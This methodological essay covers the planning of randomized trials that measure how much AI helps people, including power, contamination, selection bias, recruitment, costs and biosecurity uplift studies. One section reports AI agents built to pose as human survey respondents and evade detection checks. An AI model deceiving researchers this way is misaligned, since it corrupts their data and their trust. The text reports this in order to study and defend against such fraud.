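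Hong and colleagues chose this model after seeing how few people succeeded, which makes it a post-hoc analysis. Such analyses carry less weight than planned tests because the researchers could have chosen differently if the data had looked different. If AI had no effect and a team could pick the best of five independent analyses, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed the 5% significance threshold. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by fitting four versions of the model, choosing between them by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and reporting that the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. These steps protect against a convenient choice among the four versions, but the researchers still decided to pool the tasks after seeing the results.

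Some late changes are less suspect than others. The team lowered the success threshold for virus production after the sessions had ended, and replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test. It made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which arm, so it could not have used them to steer the result.

The most favourable comparison for AI is also weaker evidence than it appears. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). This was one of several secondary comparisons that the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. It also leaves out the people who gave up, and AI may have influenced who did.

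### When the arms differ little in their use of AI

A trial can also lose power if people in the AI arm don't open the assistant, or if people assigned to work without AI use it anyway, which is called contamination. Both weaken the comparison in the same way.

Suppose that a share a of the AI arm uses AI and a share b of the control arm does too. If using AI adds δ to a person's result, the AI arm gains aδ on average and the control arm gains bδ. The intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, is therefore

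aδ − bδ = cδ, where c = a − b

If c is the difference between the arms in the share of people who use AI, the expected effect is multiplied by c. The sample size formula divides by the square of the effect, so the required number of people is multiplied by 1/c². In the accountancy trial, the assistant added 10 points, and detecting that effect required 63 trainees per arm. If 90% of one arm and 20% of the other use AI, c is 0.7, the expected difference shrinks to 7 points, and the trial needs 129 trainees per arm.

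| Use in the AI arm | Use in the control arm | c | Sample multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 11 |
| 42% | 35% | 0.07 | 204 |

The calculation assumes that AI gives the same benefit to everyone who uses it, whichever arm they are in. The effect is diluted less than calculated if people in the control arm use a weaker free model, and more if the people who break the rules are those with the most to gain. The calculation also ignores spillovers, where control participants who never use AI pick up AI-generated ideas from friends in the other arm.

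A researcher who knows c can divide the intention-to-treat estimate by it to estimate the effect of actually using AI. In the example, 7/0.7 gives the original 10 points. But the standard error is also divided by 0.7, so the p-value stays the same and dividing does not recover the lost power.

Dropping participants who broke the rules can bias the comparison. Control participants who secretly use AI may be the ones who are struggling, in which case excluding them makes the control arm look stronger than it should. It is safer to analyse everyone as assigned and also report the result with rule-breakers excluded, as a check, as Hong and colleagues did.

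Their trial had extensive safeguards to keep AI out of the control arm. Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked email, messaging and language models, including the AI summaries in search results. People could read online forums but not post questions. The two arms worked in separate rooms, and the rules forbade studying the tasks outside the sessions.

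In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Even if all four had used AI throughout, c would be about 0.95 and the required sample would grow by only 11%. The true number may be higher, since nobody monitored participants at home, but contamination would have to have been far more common to explain the missing effect.

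Light use in the AI arm may have mattered more. Some participants in that arm sent the models almost nothing over the eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did not do clearly better at cell culture, but the estimate was imprecise and participants chose how much to use the models, so the comparison can't establish whether more use would have helped.

Dropout also diluted the effect. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures unless they had already succeeded, which is the right approach for an intention-to-treat analysis. But if 16% of each arm is counted as failures and would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the planned success rates fall from 18.8% and 40.4% to 15.7% and 33.8%, and the required sample rises from 75 to 96 people per arm. The target of 160 participants allowed for only 80 per arm.

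The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw contamination as a particular problem for AI trials. One pointed out that people in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug, whereas a control participant with an internet connection can easily find a chatbot. The interviewees suggested monitoring the control arm, supplying restricted laptops, and keeping the arms apart by staggering their schedules or recruiting from different places. Some recommended an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This gives a better estimate of b, though it can't undo the dilution.

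These precautions suit a supervised laboratory better than an office. When people do their ordinary work for months, researchers can rarely stop them from using AI, and the control condition becomes whatever tools people would have used anyway. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026) describes such a trial. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, its coding agent. It then surveyed them and a control group over six months.

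In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The figures were 34% and 25% for data cleaning, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a finding survives changes to the analysis. If the benefit depended only on whether people used AI for data analysis, the difference in use between the groups, c, would be 0.07, and the trial would need about 200 times as many people as one with full compliance.

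That overstates the problem, because the survey questions covered any use of AI. People with free access started 14% more research projects. If this increase came entirely from the 7% to 11% of people whom free access led to use AI for these jobs, they would have had to more than double the number of projects they started. Free access probably also changed how others worked, for instance by moving them from a chatbot to a more capable agent. A planner should therefore measure c by use of the system on trial, not of AI in general.

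The control group's access to AI was also changing. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about the working paper, reports that 14% of the 560 controls later paid for the subscription that includes Claude Code, compared with 31% of those who had received it free. Recruitment may have encouraged some controls to subscribe, because an MIT notice that appears to be for the same trial told every applicant what Claude Code could do.

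The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving researchers free access to AI when they could also buy it. A university deciding whether to pay for subscriptions would want that estimate, but it is a poor estimate of how much AI itself changes research, and probably too low.

### Reading a result that is not significant

The same trial did not detect an increase in finished papers. Faisal reports an estimated rise of 3.5%, with an interval from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. The data are therefore compatible with no increase, but also with a 14% increase, the same as for new projects. An interval this wide corresponds to 80% power only for an increase of about 15% or more. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

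A trial can exclude only the effects outside its confidence interval. In the Active Site trial, the risk ratio for the primary outcome was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

The data rule out the expected gain in percentage points, but not the expected doubling of the completion rate. The planned effect was a 2.1-fold increase and the forecasters expected 2.25-fold, both of which lie inside the interval for the ratio. In percentage points, the planned gain was 21.6 and the forecasters expected 15. An interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes both. Active Site says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if a large effect means nearly a tripling. The ratio probably matters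 more for biological risk, because real attackers might have more time, training or help than these students, and AI could multiply a higher starting rate.

Showing that AI does not double the success rate takes more people than detecting a doubling. The calculation uses the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error is √(2(1 − p)/(np)) when both arms have the same success rate p. For a 90% chance of excluding a doubling with one-sided 95% confidence if AI has no effect, this standard error must be at most log 2 divided by 2.93, or 0.237. At p = 6.6%, that takes about 505 people per arm, compared with 349 to detect a doubling. The Active Site trial had no realistic chance of excluding a doubling. Even if five people had finished in each arm of 76, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would have run from about 0.3 to 3.3.

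Researchers should state what their results could show, so that readers don't have to work it out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria requires a developer to state whether a result could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks the capability of concern. To meet this criterion fully, the developer must also give the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, explain why it chose them, and say whether it did so before running the test.

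In one example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, on an easy multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for more tests.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for benchmarks and offer only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but the criterion is easy to apply to them. A planner could state in advance that a trial will count as evidence against serious uplift only if the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio is below 2. The calculation above shows that a trial with 76 people per arm cannot meet that condition when the success rate is low, so the planner could recruit more people, choose a more common outcome or drop the claim. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so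 a developer can comply with it and still run a trial that is too small, provided they report what the trial could show.

The power figures that Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards are useful because they are for odds ratios of 2 and 3, which were chosen independently of the result. Some researchers instead calculate power from the observed effect. Power calculated this way depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information, and any result that narrowly misses significance will appear to have had about 50% power.

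### Why significant results from weak trials exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the accountancy trial with 20 trainees per arm, an estimate had to exceed 12.4 points in either direction to count as significant. If the assistant really adds 4 points, the trial reaches significance about 10% of the time, and only when it overestimates the gain at least threefold or shows a large loss. The significant estimates average 15 points in size, almost four times the true gain, and about one in 20 has the wrong sign. In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors.

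The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. If the assistant adds 10 points, the same trial has 35% power and its significant estimates average about 17 points, or 1.7 times the true effect. With 63 trainees per arm and 80% power, significant estimates average about 11 points.

With five successes in the control arm, the Active Site trial would have needed 13 in the AI arm for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If AI had truly raised completion by a third, any such result would have made the increase look more than four and a half times as large as it was. The published programming study by Luo and colleagues is a milder example. It found a gain of 12 percentage points, but if the true gain was 6, the study could have reached significance only by overestimating the gain.

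An exaggerated estimate can also make the next trial too small. If another firm uses the 15-point average as δ, the formula gives a sample size of 28 trainees per arm. If the true gain is 4 points, a trial of that size has 12% power, and 80% power would require 393 trainees per arm.

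## Finding participants and keeping them

The sample size formula treats participants as interchangeable, but recruiters have to find particular kinds of people. Experts are few and expensive, though a larger budget can buy more of their time. People who rely on AI increasingly refuse to work without it, and higher pay may persuade some of them to give it up for a while. Some populations of interest, such as real attackers for a misuse trial, will not take part for any fee.

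### Experts are few and expensive

One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was studying AI in legal work and recruited law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly". Such a trial estimates the uplift for law students. The estimate is too high for practising lawyers if less experienced people gain more from AI, as they did in the field experiments with developers. It is too low if only an experienced lawyer can spot the errors in a draft and make good use of the rest.

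Adding a few lawyers as a check is seldom enough to show whether the students' results apply to lawyers. With 63 students and 10 lawyers in each arm, the difference between the two groups' uplifts has a standard error of σ√(2/63 + 2/10), or 0.48σ. The trial then has 80% power only if the uplifts differ by about 1.35σ, which is 27 points on the scale of the accountancy trial. A team with that budget should limit its conclusion to students.

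Some teams recruit experts online. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how much people rely on AI advice, recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. It had 30 people per condition for a task open to anyone with an undergraduate degree, but only 20 per condition for a diagnosis task that required doctors, because Prolific had fewer doctors. In a simple comparison of two conditions, the smaller sample raises the smallest effect detectable with 80% power from d = 0.72 to d = 0.89.

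The study also excluded anyone whose diagnostic accuracy before seeing the AI's advice was close to chance, since they might have lied about their qualifications. But this rule also removes real doctors who are weak at the task, and they may be the ones AI helps most. Checking credentials before the study starts avoids this problem. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists warning signs, such as several email addresses that follow the same pattern and applicants who refuse to give professional details.

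Studies with specialists can be very small. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) had experts mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings, and its comparison between working with AI and working alone included eight or nine people. It used an exact test that considers every possible pattern of gains and losses. With eight people there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, which would miss the 0.005 threshold even if all eight had improved.

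Many researchers avoid the difficulty of recruiting experts by using other participants. *SPHERE* (2025), which proposes a reporting template for evaluations of human–AI systems, reviewed 13 language technology papers that included user evaluations and found that only three had recruited domain experts. The others used crowdworkers or students, or did not describe their participants' backgrounds. Convenience samples are cheaper, but *SPHERE* warns that their answers vary more, which uses up part of the saving. If the standard deviation is 25% larger, a trial needs 56% more participants to keep the same statistical power.

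*SPHERE* suggests recruiting through organizations that already have the right people, as one team did with an online mental health service. Researchers can also recruit through personal networks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, recruited its lawyers through school alumni. This is quick, but lawyers who went to the same school may also share training, employers and attitudes to AI.

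### Populations that nobody can recruit

In many safety studies, the actors of greatest interest are criminals, terrorists or hostile states. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed instead use students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. For example, a student may give up after a frustrating afternoon, while an attacker would keep trying for months.

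People who can stand in for attackers can be hard to recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The team invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 became usable participants, about one in 13 of those invited. Participants had to know enough to resemble a plausible attacker but not enough to count as experts. The radiological part required them to have taken a course covering radiation, which may be why it had about 120 people while the other parts had 135 to 139.

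The participants read a profile of an invented attacker, with a life history and motives, and planned from that person's point of view. This gives everyone the same goal, but it cannot reproduce an attacker's determination or fear of arrest. The study also could not test whether any plan would work, so specialists had to judge the plans on paper. The team therefore needed dozens of scarce experts as well as the hundreds of non-experts.

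A study can underestimate the risk from AI if its participants are more skilled than the attackers they represent. McCaslin and colleagues point out that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know far more about the subject. Such participants may succeed without AI, so it has little room to improve their results. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 25% but experts' only from 80% to 85%, a study of experts would find a gain of 5 percentage points and miss the 20-point gain among novices.

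Participants' skill with AI also affects the results. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee complained that researchers confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it later. Training participants, or recruiting people who already use AI well, only partly addresses this.

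When a study uses stand-ins, a finding of no uplift is therefore weaker evidence than a finding of uplift. A large gain among students shows that a model can help people with modest skill and motivation, but if students gain nothing, a determined attacker might still gain a lot.

### People who refuse to work without AI

A randomized trial needs participants who will accept either arm. In August 2025, METR began a second study of experienced open-source developers, after its first found that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) reports that developers who would accept either arm had become hard to find.

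The study covered 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks from 143 software repositories. Ten had taken part in the first study, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Developers chose tasks from their own projects and described them in advance. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

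Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The two estimates differ by only about one standard error, so they are not good evidence that returning developers gained more.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which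 limits the bias, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be of most interest.

The tasks that developers did submit had other problems. Some developers used several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was running, and then struggled to report how long a task had taken. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of time alone does not measure.

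METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so it cannot be sure why people stayed away. Its interviews and surveys suggest that developers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI, but it thinks the pay cut probably contributed. The reason affects how the estimate is biased. Developers who refuse because they depend on AI probably gain more from it than average, so their absence makes the estimated gain too low, while those who refuse because $50 is too little might gain more or less than average. The two causes can also combine, since someone might agree to work without AI for $150 but not for $50. Offering different rates to randomly chosen developers would show how much pay affects who takes part.

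### Why a larger sample does not repair selection

Suppose developers withhold a fifth of their tasks, and all tasks would take equally long without AI. AI saves 60% of the time on the withheld tasks and 5% on the rest. If w is the share withheld, the true average saving is

w × (saving on withheld tasks) + (1 − w) × (saving on submitted tasks)

which is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. The study sees only the submitted tasks and reports 5%. This gap of 11 percentage points is selection bias, an error that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it.

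This bias does not depend on the number of participants. If the standard error is 5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5% to 15%. Quadrupling the sample narrows it to between 0% and 10%, which is further from including the true value of 16%. The bias is larger if the withheld tasks are also the long ones. If, without AI, they would take three times as long as the others, the true saving in total hours is 29%, but the study's estimate is still 5%.

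TFD tried to estimate how much selection might matter in METR's data. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, that AI gave an extra benefit on the missing tasks, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the largest estimated gain. Under these assumptions, the estimated speedup rose from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup and did not present the figure as a best guess, since nobody has data on the missing work.

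Researchers can put bounds on the bias if they ask developers to log every task, including those they withhold. In the example, if developers withheld a fifth of their tasks and AI would save between 0% and 90% on those, the true average saving is between 4% and 22%, before allowing for sampling error. The method fails if developers do not log the tasks they avoid, and it cannot account for people who never joined.

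### Dropout and unfinished tasks

Participants who leave midway shrink the sample and may also bias it. The smaller sample is easy to plan for. If a share q will drop out, recruiting n/(1 − q) people leaves n.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows how large q can be when experts do long tasks. Language technology researchers had three months to turn a randomly assigned idea, written by a person or generated by AI, into a finished project, which took an average of 103 hours. They received $20 an hour and a $600 completion bonus, had their computing costs covered and could develop the projects into papers of their own. Even so, only 43 of 66 finished, a loss of 35%. At that rate, the accountancy firm would have to recruit 194 trainees to keep 126.

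The 43 projects included 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, enough for 80% power only if the effect was about d = 0.86 or larger. Human ideas scored higher after execution, but none of the differences was significant when each project counted once. All but one of the 23 people who left did so for personal reasons, which suggests that few left because of the kind of idea they received.

Dropout causes bias when it depends on the condition. Suppose everyone with the assistant in the accountancy trial finishes, but the weakest 15% of those without it give up. With a standard deviation of 20 points, losing them raises the control arm's average from 56 to 61.5, so the 10-point gain looks like 4.5 points. Recruiting replacements would not correct this if they dropped out in the same way.

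In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a way to set limits on this kind of bias. The analyst removes 15% of the AI arm to match the loss in the control arm, first taking out the people with the highest marks, then repeating the calculation with the lowest removed instead. The estimated gain is about −1 point in the first case and 10 points in the second. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would finish in either arm lies between these estimates, assuming that nobody would finish without the assistant but quit with it. Because the range is so wide, preventing dropout or marking whatever work people did before quitting is much better.

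METR's second study had a similar problem with unfinished tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the remaining ones make work without AI look quicker than it is.

### METR's alternatives and their weaknesses

METR lists several other ways to study productivity, including shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. People may tolerate a few days without AI more easily than months, but a shorter experiment covers fewer kinds of task. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would make the work less realistic than their own projects. Neither approach would recruit people who refuse to work without AI on any terms.

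Another option is to assign whole developers, rather than individual tasks, to AI or no AI. Developers then can't withhold particular tasks to avoid doing them by hand. But half of them would have to give up AI entirely, so more would refuse to take part, and the study would have less power. If 57 developers do 14 tasks each and the intraclass correlation is 0.4, such a study can detect a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations with 80% power. Assigning tasks separately lowers the detectable difference to about 0.15 standard deviations, if AI helps every developer equally.

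Some of METR's options avoid asking anyone to give up AI. One is to study existing records of software work, which are plentiful. METR estimates that Claude Code writes about 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. But people choose when to use AI, so comparing work done with and without it mixes the effect of AI with differences between people and tasks. METR also continues to test AI agents working alone, which requires no participants but does not measure how much people gain from using AI.

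Surveys are cheap and can include people who would never join a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The survey covered how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The two can differ because people may use AI for many quick tasks that were hardly worth doing before.

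The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task, a far larger reduction than either estimate from the second developer study. Selection in that study probably explains some of the gap, but exaggeration in the survey may explain much of it. Developers in METR's first study overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

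The survey also has selection problems. METR found participants on GitHub and X, in academic directories and through its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly people had estimated such gains before. METR thinks managers or productivity researchers may give less biased answers about the value of employees' work, so it recommends that AI companies ask them.

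### Fake participants in online panels

Online panels supply participants quickly, but some responses come from AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as a plausible person would. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

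Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a panel that tracks members' devices and behaviour over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed that such agents are possible but did not show that they are common.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best evidence on how common AI agents are among online survey participants. They tested seven online sources and, for comparison, 211 people who took the survey in person. They checked for unnatural typing, answers that showed more knowledge than a person would have, and obedience to hidden instructions that only a machine would read. The last column of the table below shows the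 effect on a trial if everyone who failed a check were an AI agent that performed equally well in both arms. The multiplier is 1/c², as for contamination, but c is now the share of participants who are real people.

| Source | Failed at least one check | Sample multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | n/a |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 1.13 |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 1.20 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 1.26 |
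| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 1.29 |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 1.36 |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 1.55 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 2.87 |

The multipliers are probably too high, because people who paste text or look up answers can also fail the checks. Mechanical Turk, the oldest of the large platforms, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged as AI fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and noted that outsiders cannot test its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to a less selective sample.

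People who use a chatbot to write their answers are a separate problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. Based mostly on copy-and-paste patterns, they suspected AI help in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-generated ones. Some had kept those answers in their data without treating them differently.

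Simple defences against AI use can have side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Checking for people who finished too quickly would not have caught the suspected AI users, who tended to take longer than everyone else.

Low pay currently offers some protection against AI agents posing as participants. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all their checks to build such an agent. The checks never caught it, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. A human-subject AI evaluation may pay far more for an hour or more of skilled work, which could make a similar agent profitable.

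Researchers also cannot run ordinary AI detectors on the finished work in these evaluations, because one arm is supposed to use AI. Excluding only control participants who appear to have used it would make the arms differ. Screening people before assigning them is safer. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend running a short preliminary study and inviting only those who answer it well to the main study. One of their checks used a video, and *Generative Gap Filling* reports that 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of AI agents passed it.

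If a fifth of applicants fail such a screen, the planner has to screen 25% more people than the trial needs. Screening them out is cheaper than leaving them in, which could require 56% more participants. But someone can pass honestly and still use a chatbot in the main study. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider live supervised sessions the most reliable safeguard, though these sessions take far more staff time.

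## Money, staff time and ethics review

Expert participants, screening and supervised sessions all cost money. To see how far a budget will go, a planner has to separate the costs that grow with the sample from those she would pay even for a small trial:

total cost = F + aA + N(r + hw + g)

F is the fixed cost of task design, pilots, ethics review, software, space and core staff. A is the cost of setting up one arm, and a is the number of arms. For each of the N participants, the team pays r for recruitment and materials, w per hour for h hours of work, and g for grading.

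Suppose the accountancy firm has fixed costs of $40,000 and spends $5,000 to set up each arm. Each trainee adds $270: $50 for recruitment, $160 for four hours of work and $60 for marking. The trial of 126 trainees, which can detect a 10-point gain, then costs about $84,000. With twice that budget, the firm can afford 437 trainees and detect a gain of 5.4 points, because the fixed and setup costs stay the same.

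Extra arms are expensive because each needs its own set-up and participants. Testing a second assistant adds $5,000 for set-up and 63 trainees, or about $22,000 in total. If several assistants share one control group, making that group larger saves some of this money. With k assistants, the cheapest plan gives the control arm about √k times as many people as each assistant's arm. For four assistants, a design with 92 controls and 48 people per assistant (284 in total) gives comparisons with the control that are as precise as those from five arms of 63 (315 in total). However, it makes comparisons between the assistants less precise.

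The model is inaccurate when costs rise unevenly with sample size. Once a laboratory is full, adding one more participant requires a second shift or a second room. Pay per participant can also rise if the first ten lawyers take part as a favour and the next fifty want their usual fee.

### The bill for the Active Site trial

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or $80 for each hour they were due to attend. It also took four people more than a year of dedicated work to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit participants and run the sessions. The next table shows what drives each kind of cost, with details from Hong and colleagues.

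| Cost | Grows with | In the Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task design and pilots | New tasks | Five laboratory tasks |
| Keeping conditions apart | Arms | Separate rooms, with AI blocked in one |
| Pay | Participants and hours | 156 scheduled hours each |
| Space and equipment | People working at once | Two shifts a day |
| Grading | Participants and attempts | Unlimited attempts, with up to eight DNA samples a day per person for sequencing |
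| AI access | Participants and use | At most 1.4 million tokens each |

Righetti gives no breakdown of the $1.9 million, but later pay rates give a rough idea of the largest variable cost. Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician*, a job advertisement for sessions in summer 2026, offered $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. At those rates, paying 153 people for full attendance would cost between $660,000 and $990,000, or 35% to 52% of the 2025 budget.

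Righetti writes that most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model for the same participants to choose from does cost little. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and even at $75 per million tokens, the heaviest user's 1.4 million would have cost only $105. But if participants can switch freely between models, the trial can't estimate the effect of any one of them. An extra arm of 75 people to test one model separately would cost $320,000 to $490,000 in pay alone.

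Much of the cost grows with the sample. The trial would have needed about 698 people to detect a doubling of the low completion rate it found. At the average cost per participant, a trial of that size would cost $8.7 million. If each extra person added only the lowest pay in the 2026 advertisement, the total would still be $4.3 million, excluding the extra materials, supervision and grading.

### Comparing the cost with benchmarks

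Righetti argues that $1.9 million is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses, and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. The LAB-Bench figure matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250 that Open Philanthropy recommended to FutureHouse, a nonprofit, for biology benchmarks. The grant may cover more than one benchmark, so it is weak evidence of what LAB-Bench itself cost.

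The comparison also leaves out the cost of reruns. Spread over ten models, building VCT costs $40,000 per model and building LAB-Bench costs $290,000, plus a small amount for computing. Running a separate trial for each model at Active Site's price would cost $1.9 million per model, or $19 million in total.

Righetti accepts that being able to rerun benchmarks is an advantage, but replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months. Once a model outperforms experts on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show that the model lacks expert knowledge. If a benchmark stays useful for six months, replacing it twice a year costs $0.8 million at VCT's price and $5.8 million at LAB-Bench's, compared with $3.8 million for two trials. His argument therefore holds against LAB-Bench but not VCT. Trial results also go out of date, although those from a control group without AI may last longer.

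Benchmarks need paid people too, but only once, because the same human results can be used to assess every later model. Open Philanthropy also funded SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to compare models' VCT scores with those of experts working in groups, since the original comparison was with individual virologists.

The stronger reason to pay for a trial is that its result can differ from what benchmarks suggest. Before this one, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on VCT questions in their own specialties. The trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk.

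### Whether staff or money is scarcer

Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled people holds the field back more than a lack of money, especially a shortage of people who can run a complicated operation well. Someone has to work out how novices should learn to use a new model, and how to find wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. He expects later trials to go faster because the first team has learned how to run one. He also encourages readers of the essay to apply for jobs at Active Site, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

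Ten of the 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had worked on only one uplift study, so experience of several is rare. Teams also keep solving the same problems separately, because companies and security rules limit what they can share.

But the interviewee who settled for law students said that researchers "just run up against budget constraints". The difference probably comes from the participants. Paying 126 students $30 an hour for eight hours each costs about $30,000. Paying the same number of lawyers $300 an hour costs about $302,000, and a better operations team would do little to reduce that. Money limits short studies of expensive professionals more than staffing does, while the reverse is true for long laboratory studies of novices. More money would also ease some of the staff shortage, since higher and steadier pay would attract people who have run clinical trials.

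Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed several ways to spread or avoid these costs. Organizations could share a library of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to design and pilot its own. A company could use AI agents in place of human participants in early pilots to find unclear instructions or unintended shortcuts, though agents may not behave as people do. One academic pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway. If a company chose at random who got access first, the people still waiting would form a control group at little extra cost. This would not help measure misuse before release, because the comparison requires some people to have the product already.

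### A ten-person pilot

A team can also run a much smaller study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

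Participants had three days to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, a harmless protein. Anyone who failed could try once more, with brief guidance from an expert. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it completed all three days. After two attempts, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

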